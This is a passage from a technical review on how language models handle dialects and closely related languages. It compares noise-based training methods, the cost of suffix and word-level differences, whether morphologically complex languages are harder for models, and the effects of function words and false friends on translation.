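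The advantage of random errors over sound changes varied between dialects. In name recognition, sound changes did as well or slightly better in four of the six German varieties, and the overall difference came from Alsatian and Limburgish. Srivastava and Chiang also tested random errors on Qwen2-7B, where German intent accuracy rose from 61.9% to 70.3%. They did not test sound changes on it, so the two methods were compared on only one model.

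In one of the corrected errors, the classifier had labelled the South Tyrolean request *stell an Wecker af 10 in der friah* ("set an alarm for 10 in the morning") as a restaurant booking, although *Wecker* ("alarm clock") has its standard spelling. When trained on text with random errors, it labelled the request correctly.

To look for an explanation, Srivastava and Chiang measured how similar the model's internal representations of a standard sentence and its dialect version were, with 1 as the maximum. For German, the similarity rose from 0.783 to 0.902 with random errors and to 0.878 with sound changes. Dialects whose representations moved closer to the standard tended to gain more accuracy, with a correlation of 0.81 for random errors and 0.70 for sound changes.

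These correlations are less informative than they look because seven of the 11 varieties with parallel test sentences are Arabic. Arabic similarity started at 0.989 and could barely rise, so the correlations mainly reflect the difference between small gains in Arabic and larger ones in German and Neapolitan. Closer representations also don't fully explain the gains in accuracy. Swapping random tokens raised German similarity to 0.871, almost as high as sound changes did, but improved intent accuracy by only 3.0 points, compared with 6.3 for sound changes.

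### Why the two studies disagree

| | *DialUp!* | Srivastava and Chiang |
|---|---|---|
| Models | M2M-100, Aya-23 | Llama-2-7B |
| Training text | sentences with English translations | web text in one language |
| Test | translation into English | classifying sentences and words |
| Random noise | replaced letters (rate 0.05) and words (0.001) | at most one letter error per word, in about a quarter of words |
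| Alternative | sounds (0.05), suffixes (0.3) and function words (0.5) | sounds only (average rate 0.06 to 0.11) |

The comparison between random noise and artificial dialects in *DialUp!* was uneven. The artificial dialects had altered suffixes and function words, and the random noise had no equivalent, so it changed much less of the text. The dialects also had replaced words, but only one in a thousand, which is too few to explain why random noise did so badly. More random noise might have helped, although tuning it made little difference in small experiments on the relatives of Hindi.

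Srivastava and Chiang may have put sound changes at a disadvantage. They used sound noise rates of up to 0.45 in German so that sound changes would break up tokens as much as the random errors did. That is three times the highest distance Bafna and colleagues estimated for a real variety. At that rate, the average seven-letter word has about three changes and only 1.5% of such words stay intact, while a word with a random error has one change.

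The task and the training text probably matter too. Translation depends on most of the words in a sentence, while classification may depend on only a few. Knowing that one sound regularly corresponds to another is therefore more useful in translation. A translation model can also learn what the altered words mean from the English sentences in its training data. A classification model may only need to become less sensitive to spelling in general.

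The random errors also differed between the two papers. *DialUp!* only replaced letters, while Srivastava and Chiang also inserted, deleted and transposed them. Their German dialects often drop letters, as in *Regnt* for *Regnet* and *s* for *es*, but the sound process replaces sounds without deleting any. In this respect, their random errors were more like the real dialects than the sound changes were.

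Both methods help a model read unfamiliar spellings, so the success of random errors is weak evidence against the view that altered spelling causes much of the loss. It does cast doubt on whether the regularity of sound changes matters. To test that, researchers could train one translation model on regular sound changes and another on the same kinds of letter changes placed at random, with the same number of altered words in each.

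## How much damage suffix changes do, and in which types of language

BLOOMZ lost accuracy gradually as Bafna and colleagues altered more of a language's suffixes. Even at a noise rate of 1, where the program changes every ending on its list, the mean loss was 50–70%. The highest noise rate estimated for a real variety in their data is 0.73, for Occitan measured from French.

Because loss rises roughly in a straight line, these figures give an approximate expected loss for any suffix distance:

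| Variety (reference language) | Estimated suffix distance | Expected loss from suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| Iraqi Arabic (Standard Arabic) | 0.08 | 4–6% |
| Malay (Indonesian) | 0.13 | 7–9% |
| Awadhi and Magahi (Hindi) | 0.26 | 13–18% |
| Maithili (Hindi) | 0.34 | 17–24% |
| Danish (German) | 0.71 | 36–50% |

A model should therefore lose a moderate share of its score to suffix changes in the relatives of Hindi and a large share in Danish. The distances are rough, though, because Bafna and colleagues estimated them from pairs of words with the same stem and, as with sounds, counted rare and common endings equally.

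### What the stem preserves

The slow rise suggests to Bafna and colleagues that the model gets most of the information it needs from word stems. The program altered six words in a Spanish sentence about the climate of Montevideo, and BLOOMZ still translated the whole sentence correctly. *Frecuentes temperaturas superiores* ("frequent temperatures above") became *frecuentec temperaturaz superiorec*, and *verano* ("summer") became *verani*.

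BLOOMZ failed on a Hindi sentence about a tradition of staying awake all Easter night to see the sunrise. Only four words had changed: *dekhne* ("to see") to *dekhnai*, *jāgne* ("staying awake") to *jāgnai*, *pūrī* ("whole") to *pūrā*, and *rāt* ("night") to *rāṭ*. The model wrote that in some places "Easter is celebrated with a full moon".

The error probably started with *rāt*, which has no suffix. The program treated the end of the word as a suffix and changed a consonant in this three-letter word. *Pūrā* is an ordinary Hindi form that can mean "full", so BLOOMZ seems to have kept that meaning and guessed the rest. The failure is therefore partly due to a damaged stem, and it doesn't count against the explanation.

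Errors in a real variety also fit this explanation. Bafna and colleagues attributed seven of BLOOMZ's 43 faulty translations from Awadhi to suffix changes alone. All seven were partly correct, and six had the wrong tense or person, which verb endings mark. Another 19 translations broke down completely, and in 16 of those both suffixes and function words had changed.

### Why the test is mild

The program changes about half the sounds in a suffix, usually replacing consonants with similar ones. It doesn't remove the suffix or swap it for an unrelated one. For example, *-es* can become *-ec*, which a model may still recognise. A suffix of two sounds also has about a one in four chance of staying the same, unless the program redraws when nothing changes.

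Endings in real related languages can differ more than the ones the program produces. Hindi *kahā* ("told") corresponds to Bhojpuri *kahalas*, and a model could not match the two endings by undoing a sound change. A real variety may also lack an ending that the reference language has. If the program replaced endings with unrelated ones, accuracy would probably fall faster.

Damage to words such as *rāt* has the opposite effect, because it makes the artificial text harder than changing only true suffixes would. Nobody has measured how far the two errors cancel out, so 50–70% is a rough guide to the value of suffixes in general.

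### Arabic, Indonesian and German

The damage varied by reference language. In translation, suffix noise harmed Arabic and Indonesian most, while replacing content words was particularly harmful for German. Bafna and colleagues suggest that Arabic and Indonesian are vulnerable because of their rich word structure, and German because it joins words into compounds, so replacing a word removes more information. They did not test either explanation.

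The first explanation fits Arabic better than Indonesian. Indonesian verbs don't change for tense or person, and several of the language's most common affixes are prefixes, such as the *me-* in *memilih* ("choose"), which the program doesn't change. But both languages attach some pronouns to the ends of words, such as Indonesian *-nya* and Arabic *-hu*, which can both mean "his". Changing word endings in these languages may therefore damage pronouns that French or German would write as separate function words, though this is also a conjecture.

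The explanation for German needs a correction, because compounding removes meaning in larger pieces but doesn't increase the average amount lost. "Satellite phone" is one word in German, *Satellitentelefon*, and two in Indonesian, *telepon satelit*. If the program replaces 30% of content words, it destroys the German compound 30% of the time. In Indonesian, it destroys both words 9% of the time and one of them 42% of the time. On average, 30% of the meaning disappears in both languages, but losing it in larger pieces leaves the model fewer clues for guessing what is missing.

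BLOOMZ's low exposure to German is another possible reason, but it would not explain why Arabic and Indonesian, which also had higher losses than French and Spanish, were most sensitive to a different type of change.

### Word structure that the program cannot change

Arabic forms many words by changing the vowels between the consonants of a root. Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor (2025), in *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages*, give the example of the root *k-t-b*, which appears in *kataba* ("he wrote") and *kātib* ("writer"). They excluded Arabic, Hebrew and Amharic because they found too few words in these languages that divide neatly into a stem and affixes.

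A program that alters only endings therefore misses many of the ways Arabic varieties could differ. This matters less in writing than in speech, because Arabic spelling normally leaves out short vowels. A change to the long *ā* in *kātib* would appear in a text model's input, but a change to the short vowels in *kataba* usually would not.

Turkish poses a different problem because it stacks suffixes. For example, *arabaları* consists of *araba* ("car"), the plural suffix *-lar* and another suffix, *-ı*. The noise program works with common strings of letters at the ends of words, so it could treat *-lar* and *-ları* as separate endings and give each its own new form. The plural would then look different in *arabalar* and *arabaları*.

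The Spanish example shows a mild form of this, with the plural *-s* becoming *c* in *frecuentec* and *z* in *temperaturaz*. Real relatives also have suffixes with several forms, but a Turkic language that changes its plural suffix usually changes it throughout its vocabulary. A model could learn that one correspondence and apply it to thousands of words. Artificial relatives of Turkish may be less regular than real ones, and so less useful for training.

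### Gains from training in six language families

*DialUp!* offers indirect evidence on this, since its training on artificial dialects helped some families much more than others. The table gives the average BLEU scores of the varieties that each model translated poorly, and the gain from training at one fixed set of noise rates. (The gain of 5.4 mentioned earlier for the relatives of Hindi came from a version with varied rates.)

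| Family (reference language) | M2M-100 before | Gain | Aya-23 before | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance (Italian) | 9.6 | +11.5 | 17.1 | +7.9 |
| Indic (Hindi) | 12.6 | +5.0 | 20.4 | +2.8 |
| French-related creoles (Haitian) | 5.9 | +2.7 | 7.3 | +3.0 |
| Turkic (Turkish) | 5.0 | +2.5 | 7.9 | +2.9 |
| Austronesian (Indonesian) | 10.8 | +1.9 | 7.6 | +2.1 |
| Arabic (Standard Arabic) | 20.2 | +1.0 | 23.5 | +0.4 |

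Bafna and colleagues attribute the small Turkic gains partly to their suffix-finding method, which handles stacked suffixes badly. For Arabic, they point to spelling, which hides sound differences, so the written varieties differ mainly in vocabulary, syntax and style. The Arabic test sentences are also very close to the standard language. On a scale of how dialectal a text is, they averaged only 28%, compared with 59% for another collection covering the same varieties.

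In another experiment, they used word lists to replace a variety's function words with those of the reference language. This changed 33–43% of the words in the Indic, Romance and Austronesian varieties, but only about 15% in Turkic and 16% in Arabic. They suggest that grammatical elements in Turkic and Arabic are often attached to other words, so a method that matches only whole words misses them.

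The ranking of the gains is weaker evidence about suffixes. With Aya-23, the Turkic varieties gained as much as the Indic ones. Even with M2M-100, the Turkic gain was half of a very low starting score, a larger proportion than in Indic. The Austronesian varieties gained less than the Turkic ones, although they don't have such long chains of suffixes, perhaps because some, such as Samoan and Tagalog, are distant from Indonesian. The relatives of Italian gained most, although Italian has many verb endings.

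The training mixed changes to sounds, suffixes and function words. For the relatives of Hindi, training on sound changes alone worked nearly as well as the mix. The gains for Romance languages may be large simply because many of their words are recognisable variants of Italian ones.

### Whether complex languages are harder for models

The results for Arabic and Indonesian touch on a wider dispute about whether, and why, language models do worse in languages with complex word structure. In *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, Arnett and Bergen (2024) compared agglutinative and fusional languages. Agglutinative languages such as Turkish tend to use a separate suffix for each piece of grammatical information, while fusional languages such as Spanish often combine several pieces in one ending. For example, the *-aron* of *levantaron* ("they raised")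 marks the past tense, the third person and the plural.

They first confirmed that there was a gap. In a set of 1,989 small models covering 252 languages, each trained on text in one language, the models for agglutinative languages had higher perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. The difference remained after Arnett and Bergen allowed for language family, model size and the number of training tokens. They then tested three explanations:

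| Possible cause | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The tokenizer splits words in the wrong places | How often it put a boundary between stem and suffix | 66% in agglutinative languages, 53% in fusional ones |
| The tokenizer is less efficient | Number of tokens for the same content | 3.5% more in agglutinative languages, but no correlation with perplexity |
| The models had less training text | Perplexity after adjusting the amount of text | 144 and 133, no longer a significant difference (p = 0.077) |

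The first result is the opposite of what the explanation predicts. The second leaves a small role for the tokenizer, because a measure of how evenly it uses its vocabulary explained about 3% of the variation in perplexity, compared with 10% for the type of language.

The third test accounts for how many bytes each language needs to store text. In the usual encoding, a basic Latin letter takes one byte and a Khmer character takes three, so the same number of bytes holds much less content in Khmer. Arnett and Bergen used another set of models, called Goldfish, whose developers had given each language more text in proportion to the bytes it needs. The gap was no longer significant in these models, so Arnett and Bergen concluded that differences in the amount of data cause it and that no language is harder for a model because of its word structure.

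### Objections to the three tests

Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, dispute that conclusion. The Goldfish models differed from the earlier ones in languages, tokenizers, vocabulary size and amount of text, and any of these differences could have narrowed the gap. Only three languages appeared in all three tests. They recommend training two models for each language that differ only in whether the amount of text is adjusted.

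They also object to concluding that the difference has disappeared because it is not statistically significant. The p-value is 0.077, so if the two types of language were equally hard, a gap at least this large would still appear in about one of every 13 repeats. This is weak evidence of a difference.

Poelman and colleagues criticize Arnett and Bergen's test because it checks only the boundary after the stem, which is a problem for words with several suffixes. For the Turkish word *arabaları* (*araba-lar-ı*), a tokenizer that produces *araba* and *ları* gets full credit, although it has merged two suffixes, while one that produces *arabalar* and *ı* gets no credit. Poelman and colleagues instead checked every boundary in a word and found that the Goldfish tokenizers identified 62% of the boundaries in English, 34% in Turkish, 35% in Finnish and 70% in Hungarian. Hungarian is agglutinative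 like Turkish and Finnish, so the type of language does not predict the result.

It is uncertain whether correct boundaries help a model. Arnett and colleagues extended the first test to 70 languages and compared the results with existing models' scores on seven tasks. How closely tokens matched word structure explained at most 2.4% of the variation in scores, and scores were slightly lower where the match was closer. But their method still treats everything after the stem as a single suffix, so it can't show whether splitting stacked suffixes correctly would help.

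A small experiment with Quechua, another agglutinative language, had the opposite result. *QuechuaTok* (2026) trained two Spanish-to-Quechua translation models that differed only in their Quechua tokenizer. The model whose tokenizer largely preserved the boundaries between suffixes scored higher on both measures of translation quality. Its vocabulary was also larger, at 22,000 pieces compared with 16,000, so the boundaries may not explain all of the advantage. Both models had to write Quechua, which may depend more on correct suffixes than reading it does.

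### The problem with perplexity

Perplexity may be the weakest part of the comparison. It is an average per token, so a tokenizer that cuts text into more pieces can make a model look better, because each piece is easier to predict. *Apples to Apples?* (2026), which Arnett co-wrote, lists Arnett's earlier study with Bergen among those that used a problematic measure. The 2026 paper examined 50 small models in ten languages, each trained on translations of the same text. The more tokens the text was split into, the lower the perplexity tended to be, with a correlation of −0.93. Measured by perplexity, GPT-2 appeared better at Russian than at English, even though it was trained on English.

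This bias probably did not create the original gap. Agglutinative languages needed slightly more tokens, which should have lowered their perplexity and made the gap look smaller. But the bias could have affected the change between the two sets of models, because they used different tokenizers.

*Apples to Apples?* recommends adding up a model's uncertainty over each whole sentence and comparing the totals across translations. In its ten languages, these totals had no significant correlation with the number of tokens, letters or bytes. Poelman and colleagues doubt that this comparison is fair, because one Spanish sentence can correspond to both "Do you know how to play chess" and "Can you play chess", and a model may be less uncertain about one than the other. The results in *Apples to Apples?* answer this objection for one pair of languages. When it compared English sentences with two independent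 German translations, English had the lower total each time, and the ranking became stable at around 500 sentences.

Poelman and colleagues also propose a different explanation for the gap. In a word built from many suffixes, each token has more possible neighbours, so the next token is harder to predict. They counted how many different tokens occur next to each token within words, using translated speeches from the European Parliament. The average was 2.1 in English, 4.0 in German and 7.1 in Finnish. The three agglutinative languages had the highest averages, though Estonian only just exceeded Lithuanian. They have not yet shown that these counts predict how well a model performs.

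Other evidence suggests that word structure has some effect, but that its size varies. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* reports that Cotterell and colleagues (2018) found worse results in languages with richer word structure, and that the effect largely disappeared when they replaced each word with its dictionary form. The review concludes that a feature can do harm with one tokenizer or amount of text and hardly matter with another. But it relies partly on Arnett and Bergen's results, so the objections to their tests also weaken its conclusion.

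*Dependency Parsing Across the Resource Spectrum* (2026) counts errors in the analysis of sentence structure instead of measuring perplexity. Languages with more complex words had more errors, even after controlling for the amount of training data. The effect was modest and depended heavily on one language, Xhosa. The study measured complexity by the variety of words in a text, which depends on vocabulary as well as suffixes. The effect was weaker in a model trained further on African languages, so exposure seems to offset part of the difficulty.

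### Complexity and distance

A language's own complexity is distinct from how much its endings differ from those of a related language. Arnett and Bergen compared models on languages the models had been trained on. Bafna and colleagues measured what share of its score a trained model loses when the endings change. Expressing the loss as a share largely removes the effect of the reference language's difficulty.

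Suffix distance can be high where word structure is simple and low where it is complex. Danish verbs are simpler than German ones because they have the same form for every person, but Danish has a suffix distance of 0.71 from German. Arabic has a much more complicated word structure, yet the eight Arabic varieties have suffix distances of only 0.01 to 0.18 from the standard language, although those estimates miss any differences inside the words.

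Morphological complexity would increase accuracy loss on a related variety if it made each suffix change more harmful. The high losses of Arabic and Indonesian under suffix noise are consistent with that, but two languages can't establish it, especially since models' exposure to them also differs from their exposure to French and Spanish. Turkish and Finnish would be more informative because they use long chains of suffixes, but neither was among the seven languages that Bafna and colleagues altered to measure loss.

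## Whether content words or function words matter more

Two experiments by the same research group seem to conflict. Bafna and colleagues found that replacing a given share of the content words in a text lowered BLOOMZ's scores more than distorting the same share of the function words. In *DialUp!*, they did the reverse, using word lists to replace some of the words in real text from a related variety with words from the reference language, then having a model translate the mixed text into English. In that experiment, function words mattered more.

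The table gives the average change in BLEU for varieties that each model had translated poorly.

| Family | M2M-100, content words | M2M-100, function words | Aya-23, content words | Aya-23, function words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indic | +0.3 | +12.0 | −1.1 | +5.6 |
| Romance | +1.6 | +8.0 | −1.0 | +4.7 |
| French-related creoles | +2.5 | +3.7 | −3.8 | −3.3 |
| Turkic | +1.4 | +1.0 | −0.6 | +0.3 |
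| Arabic | −2.2 | +0.8 | −6.2 | −1.8 |
| Austronesian | −0.4 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.4 |
| Average | +0.5 | +4.3 | −1.9 | +1.3 |

The creole figures are misleading because the team had word lists for only three creoles but compared their scores with a baseline averaged over eight. Measured against those three creoles' own baselines, Aya-23's scores changed by only −0.4 and +0.1. The error shifts the content-word and function-word figures equally, so the gap between them stays the same.

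M2M-100 scored 20.8 points lower on relatives of Hindi than on Hindi itself, and swapping function words recovered more than half of that loss. Before the swap, it translated one Maithili sentence about a sports team as a string of random letters. Afterward, it correctly wrote that the players "had disciplined defense" and conveyed the gist of most of the rest.

### How many words change

The two results are compatible because the expected loss is the slope times the distance. Content words have the steeper slope, but in close relatives a much smaller share of content words than function words differs. The table shows Bafna and colleagues' estimates of both shares and the ratio between them.

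| Variety (reference language) | Function words | Content words | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magahi (Hindi) | 0.70 | 0.14 | 5.0 |
| Awadhi (Hindi) | 0.67 | 0.15 | 4.5 |
| Maithili (Hindi) | 0.81 | 0.20 | 4.1 |
| Chhattisgarhi (Hindi) | 0.67 | 0.18 | 3.7 |
| Bhojpuri (Hindi) | 0.79 | 0.24 | 3.3 |
| Malay (Indonesian) | 0.46 | 0.19 | 2.4 |
| Danish (German) | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| Occitan (French) | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.5 |
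| Icelandic (German) | 0.99 | 0.75 | 1.3 |

Content words and function words cause equal losses when the slope for content words is steeper by this same ratio. In Magahi, function words cause the larger loss unless the slope for content words is more than five times as steep as the slope for function words. In Icelandic, the threshold is only 1.3 times. If the slope for content words were three times as steep, a figure chosen only for illustration, function words would cause the larger loss in all five relatives of Hindi, and content words would in the other four varieties.

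This assumes that the two losses add together, which results from the artificial languages support. Replacing content words raised the loss at about the same rate whether the program had already selected none, half or 80% of the function words for distortion, although the loss started higher when it had selected more.

The content-word shares are probably too high, because a wrongly matched pair in the word list also counts as a replaced word. If so, the true ratios are even larger. When Bafna and colleagues checked 300 entries by hand for Maithili and Chhattisgarhi, most estimates changed by no more than 0.05, but the content-word share for Chhattisgarhi fell from 0.18 to about 0.08.

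All these shares count each distinct word once, however often it occurs, which hides how much of a text function words make up. One of the Spanish test sentences contains the list *los bisones, los uapatíes, los alces, los osos y prácticamente todos los animales grandes* ("bison, elk, moose, bears and practically all large animals"). Half of its 14 words are function words, but only three of these are distinct, because *los* occurs five times alongside *y* and *todos*. The seven content words are all different.

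If 70% of function words and 20% of content words changed, as in the relatives of Hindi, this list would have about five altered function words and one or two altered content words. The number depends heavily on *los*, because a variety with its own form of that word changes five of the 14 words, while a variety that keeps *los* can change at most two function words. An estimate that counts *los* and a rare preposition equally can therefore be far from the share of altered words in running text.

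The repetition also makes function words easy to repair with a few dictionary entries. Three entries would cover half of the Spanish list, while the other half would need seven. *Beyond BLEU* (2026) reports that the German test sentences of a sign language benchmark contain 74 distinct function words, used 34.5 times each on average, and 789 distinct content words, used 6.7 times each. The ten most common function words account for 76% of all function-word uses. These sentences come from weather forecasts, which are unusually repetitive, but *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (Yang, Getz and Wilcox, 2026) examined 186 languages and found that in all of them function words are a small set that makes up a disproportionate share of the text.

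### The mistakes each kind of change causes

When function words changed, BLOOMZ could often infer the meaning from the content words. In one Spanish sentence, *las cabras fueron domesticadas* ("the goats were domesticated") became *luc cabras fiaom domesticadas*, and the translation was still nearly right.

When BLOOMZ made mistakes, it typically connected the content words wrongly. One Spanish sentence described protests, sometimes violent, over elections that in some cases had not taken place since 2011. The program changed *desde* ("since") to *ceztu*, and BLOOMZ attached the date to the protests, writing "In 2011, there were violent protests". An Indonesian sentence said that a couple could make an adoption plan for their baby. After the program distorted the words for "can", "for" and "their", BLOOMZ wrote "The couple decided to adopt a baby", as if the couple were adopting a child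 rather than giving one up.

Other failures occurred when a function word was part of a fixed construction. The sentence about large animals begins *sin perjuicio de cuán mansos puedan lucir*, "no matter how docile they may look". After *cuán* ("how") became *ceám*, BLOOMZ translated the opening literally as "Without prejudice to the fact that" and left out the docility. With another sentence, it copied the Spanish instead of translating it.

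When a content word is replaced, the model has to infer its meaning or skip it. BLOOMZ sometimes inferred the meaning well. In a sentence saying that all matter is composed of small particles called atoms, the words for "composed", "particles" and "small" became *tespolaci*, *piamplesc* and *obleyón*. BLOOMZ still translated the sentence correctly, probably because the statement is so familiar that "matter" and "atoms" were enough to identify it.

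BLOOMZ guessed wrongly when the context allowed several answers. For example, when *insecto parásito* ("parasitic insect") became *insecto ingaren*, BLOOMZ translated it as "insectivore". It also copied invented words into the English, as in "The devasalv in space receives the call", where *devasalv* stood for "satellite". A reader can see that something is missing from that translation, but nothing in the sentence about the couple adopting a baby would alert them to the error.

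### Distorted words and invented words

The artificial languages do not compare the two kinds of word fairly, because the program replaces content words but only distorts function words. BLOOMZ may still recognise *dodus* as *todos*, but the form of *devasalv* gives no clue that it stands for *satélite*. Part of the difference in slope therefore comes from how severe the changes are, not from the kind of word.

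The program also misclassified some words. In a sentence about a search for a crash site, it treated *mal* ("bad") as a function word and changed it to *ah*. BLOOMZ's translation included the rough terrain but not the bad weather. The function-word slope therefore partly reflects changes to content words.

Function words in real related languages can differ far more than the distorted ones. "With" is *sāth* in Hindi and *jaure* in one of the Magahi test sentences, and no plausible set of sound changes connects the two. M2M-100 translated *jaure* as a name, "Jure".

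The training experiments in *DialUp!* suggest that such cases are common. Training M2M-100 on artificial dialects raised its score on relatives of Hindi by 5.4 BLEU, and also replacing their function words with Hindi ones increased the gain to 13.0. So even after training on distorted function words, the model still misread many real ones. The slope measured with BLOOMZ probably understates how much function words reduce accuracy in these varieties.

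A fairer test would replace both kinds of word with invented ones. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) does this with either English main verbs or English auxiliaries such as *have* and *will*. However, its prompts ask the model to generate text in the new language, so they don't measure how well it understands text. To test this, researchers could have models translate running text in which either content words or function words are replaced, with the same number of replacements in each case.

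### What the failed content-word swaps show

The small effect of swapping content words could mean that differences in content words do little harm, or that the swaps do about as much harm as good. Results for languages that a model already knows well help distinguish these explanations.

Aya-23 was trained on Spanish, French, Portuguese and Romanian, so replacing some words in these languages with Italian ones can hardly raise its score. Any drop is mostly a side effect of the method.

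| Language | BLEU before | Content words swapped | Function words swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 29.0 | −10.1 | −4.6 |
| French | 44.0 | −15.5 | −9.8 |
| Portuguese | 46.9 | −15.8 | −7.7 |
| Romanian | 42.0 | −15.3 | −10.2 |

On average, swapping content words lowered the score by 35%, and swapping function words lowered it by 20%. If the side effects were proportionally the same in the poorly translated Romance varieties, where Aya-23 started from 17.1 BLEU, they would lower the score by about 6.0 points for content words and 3.4 for function words. The score actually fell by 1.0 point with content words swapped and rose by 4.7 with function words swapped, so the benefit before side effects would be about 5 points for content words and 8 for function words. This estimate is rough because a model may react differently to mixed text in a language it hardly knows. But it suggests that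 side effects account for nearly half of the gap between the two observed changes, and that unfamiliar content words do considerable harm.

Dictionary swaps likely do some harm by replacing words that didn't need replacing. By the estimates above, at least three quarters of the content words in the relatives of Hindi are identical or recognisably similar to the Hindi words. A swap also replaces any of these that are in the dictionary, and the replacement can be worse than the original.

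Content words also have more synonyms and senses than function words. In one Sicilian sentence, the Nobel committee stopped trying to contact Bob Dylan (*smisi di pruvari a cuntattàrilu*). The program replaced *pruvari* ("to try") with Italian *cercare*, which can mean "try" or "look for". M2M-100 translated it in the wrong sense, producing "stopped looking at cuntattàrilu".

Bafna and colleagues attribute the poor results to such problems of sense and naturalness, and to errors in the dictionaries. Dictionary errors can't be the whole explanation, because content-word swaps lowered Aya-23's Sicilian score by 0.6 points even with a large, carefully made dictionary. Function-word swaps raised the score by 3.7 points.

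The function-word lists also had many errors. In the Maithili sports sentence, for instance, part of the phrase for "excellent team work" became the Hindi subject marker *ne*. Three of the researchers checked 100 entries for each of four language pairs and report average accuracies of 83.6% and 56.5%. One figure is for identifying function words and the other is for translating them, but the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which is which. The swaps helped despite these errors, so more accurate lists would probably help more.

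The team also argues that software can match function words across languages more reliably than content words, because function words are so frequent. In *Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Part-of-Speech Tagging with Monolingual Corpora Only* (2026), however, taggers that depended on automatically matched words were less accurate for function words than for content words, except for conjunctions such as "and". The paper suggests that the matching was weaker for these words. Its target languages include Turkish and Portuguese, so many of its language pairs are probably much less alike than Hindi and Maithili. When two languages express grammatical meaning differently, a function word in one may have no single equivalent in the other.

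### Close and distant relatives

Under a different scoring method, function words do not always matter more. *Beyond BLEU* warns that much of a BLEU score can come from function words, which a model can often supply without understanding the input. As a check, the table gives the change in M2M-100's score, out of 100, on COMET, a trained quality estimate.

| Variety | Score before | Content words swapped | Function words swapped |
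|---|---|---|---|
| Maithili | 57.9 | +3.9 | +16.4 |
| Chhattisgarhi | 66.4 | −2.2 | +10.0 |
| Sicilian | 44.1 | +2.6 | +8.7 |
| Uzbek | 39.5 | +11.4 | +4.9 |
| Turkmen | 34.4 | +8.2 | +3.3 |
| Samoan | 27.4 | +7.5 | +3.9 |

The large gain from function words in the relatives of Hindi is therefore not an artefact of BLEU. But for Uzbek, Turkmen and Samoan, swapping content words helped about twice as much as swapping function words. Uzbek and Samoan are distant from their reference languages, Turkish and Indonesian, and probably share fewer content words with them. This fits the break-even calculation, in which content words matter more as languages diverge.

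There are other possible reasons. Turkic languages have fewer separate function words to swap, and the translations started out so poor that a higher COMET score may not make them usable. Samoan, for example, never rose above about 5 BLEU. Māori, which is also distant from Indonesian, gained slightly more from function words (7.9) than from content words (7.4).

### Models trained without normal function words

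*DialUp!* shows that function words help translation, but it doesn't show what a model uses them for. Yang and colleagues studied this by training small models from scratch on English Wikipedia text in which they had altered 116 function words but no content words. They then altered pairs of test sentences in the same way and measured how often each model preferred the grammatical sentence to the ungrammatical one, where guessing would score 50%.

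| Function words in the text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Normal | 72.7% |
| One word for each category, such as all articles and other determiners | 70.9% |
| Ten invented variants of each word | 69.7% |
| Normal words, moved away from the edges of phrases | 69.7% |
| Normal positions, words shuffled at random | 67.0% |
| None | 60.7% |

Removing the function words lowered accuracy by 12.0 points, or 53% of the 22.7-point margin above guessing. Shuffling them removed 25% of that margin, and replacing each one with ten invented forms removed only 13%. A model can thus learn almost any set of function words if each one keeps its grammatical role. The accuracy lost on a related variety probably comes from forms that the model was not trained on.

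The results also help explain why BLOOMZ linked content words wrongly. In the typical language of the sample, 95% of function words stood at the edge of a phrase, compared with 58% of content words. Function words also occur with a narrower range of grammatical partners, so they show where a phrase begins and what kind it is. Without function words, the model has the main concepts but less information about how those concepts relate.

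Yang and colleagues also altered the test sentences given to trained models. Deleting the function words harmed performance more than blocking the model from using them while leaving their places in the sentence. This suggests that a missing function word, such as the Hindi marker *ne* that Bhojpuri lacks, could do more harm than an unfamiliar one. But these were small English models tested on judging grammar, which depends more on function words than translation does. When Pan and colleagues dropped *the* from English test questions, accuracy rarely fell.

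### Shared words and false friends

The slopes also say nothing about false friends, familiar words that another language uses in a different sense. Dutch *brand*, for example, means "fire".

Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, tested whether shared words help or confuse a model that learns two languages at once. They trained 24 models, each on English and one other language, and controlled which tokens the two languages shared. To sort these tokens by meaning, they compared how an existing multilingual model represented each one in the two languages, then divided them into a more similar half and a less similar half. They trained each model on the inference task in English and tested it in the other language.

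| Other language | All tokens shared | Only similar meanings shared | Only dissimilar meanings shared | None shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6% | 74.0% | 74.6% | 42.7% |
| German | 69.4% | 70.0% | 69.3% | 35.0% |
| Chinese | 63.3% | 60.4% | 55.9% | 36.4% |
| Arabic | 61.3% | 61.1% | 49.4% | 32.9% |
| Turkish | 49.5% | 56.1% | 52.3% | 37.8% |
| Swahili | 48.2% | 49.3% | 43.5% | 33.8% |

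Without shared tokens, most models scored close to chance. Sharing only the half of the tokens with dissimilar meanings still helped in every language. In Spanish and German, it helped as much as sharing the half with similar meanings, perhaps because the context made the intended meaning clear. In the other four languages, sharing the tokens with similar meanings helped more, although they made up only 10–20% of the text and those with dissimilar meanings made up as much as 80%.

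The paper's title is too optimistic for Turkish, where sharing every token gave a lower score than sharing only tokens with similar meanings. Kallini and colleagues trained one model for each setting, so the difference of almost seven points may be partly due to chance. The dissimilar half also includes word fragments with no clear meaning in either language, as well as actual false friends.

In *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?*, Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues (2026) studied Dutch and English using whole words that people had classified. Their list contained 2,806 words with the same form and meaning in both languages, such as *winter*, and 511 false friends. They trained models on three parts Dutch to one part English, and varied whether the two languages shared a single representation of each word. They then compared the probability the models assigned to a listed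 word in a sentence with the probability of a similar word found in only one of the languages.

When the languages shared a representation, the models found both cognates, such as *winter*, and false friends easier to predict than the comparison words. This was mainly because a word that occurs in two languages appears more often in training. Whether its meanings matched made little difference. People also read cognates faster, but false friends either slow them down or have no effect. A model can predict a word easily and still misunderstand it. For example, it may expect *brand* ("fire") after the Dutch for "the images of the" but translate it as the English word *brand*.

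In both studies, the models trained on plenty of text in both languages, so they could learn both senses of a word. A model trained on almost no text in a variety has learned only the sense in the reference language. False friends should therefore reduce its accuracy more than these results suggest.

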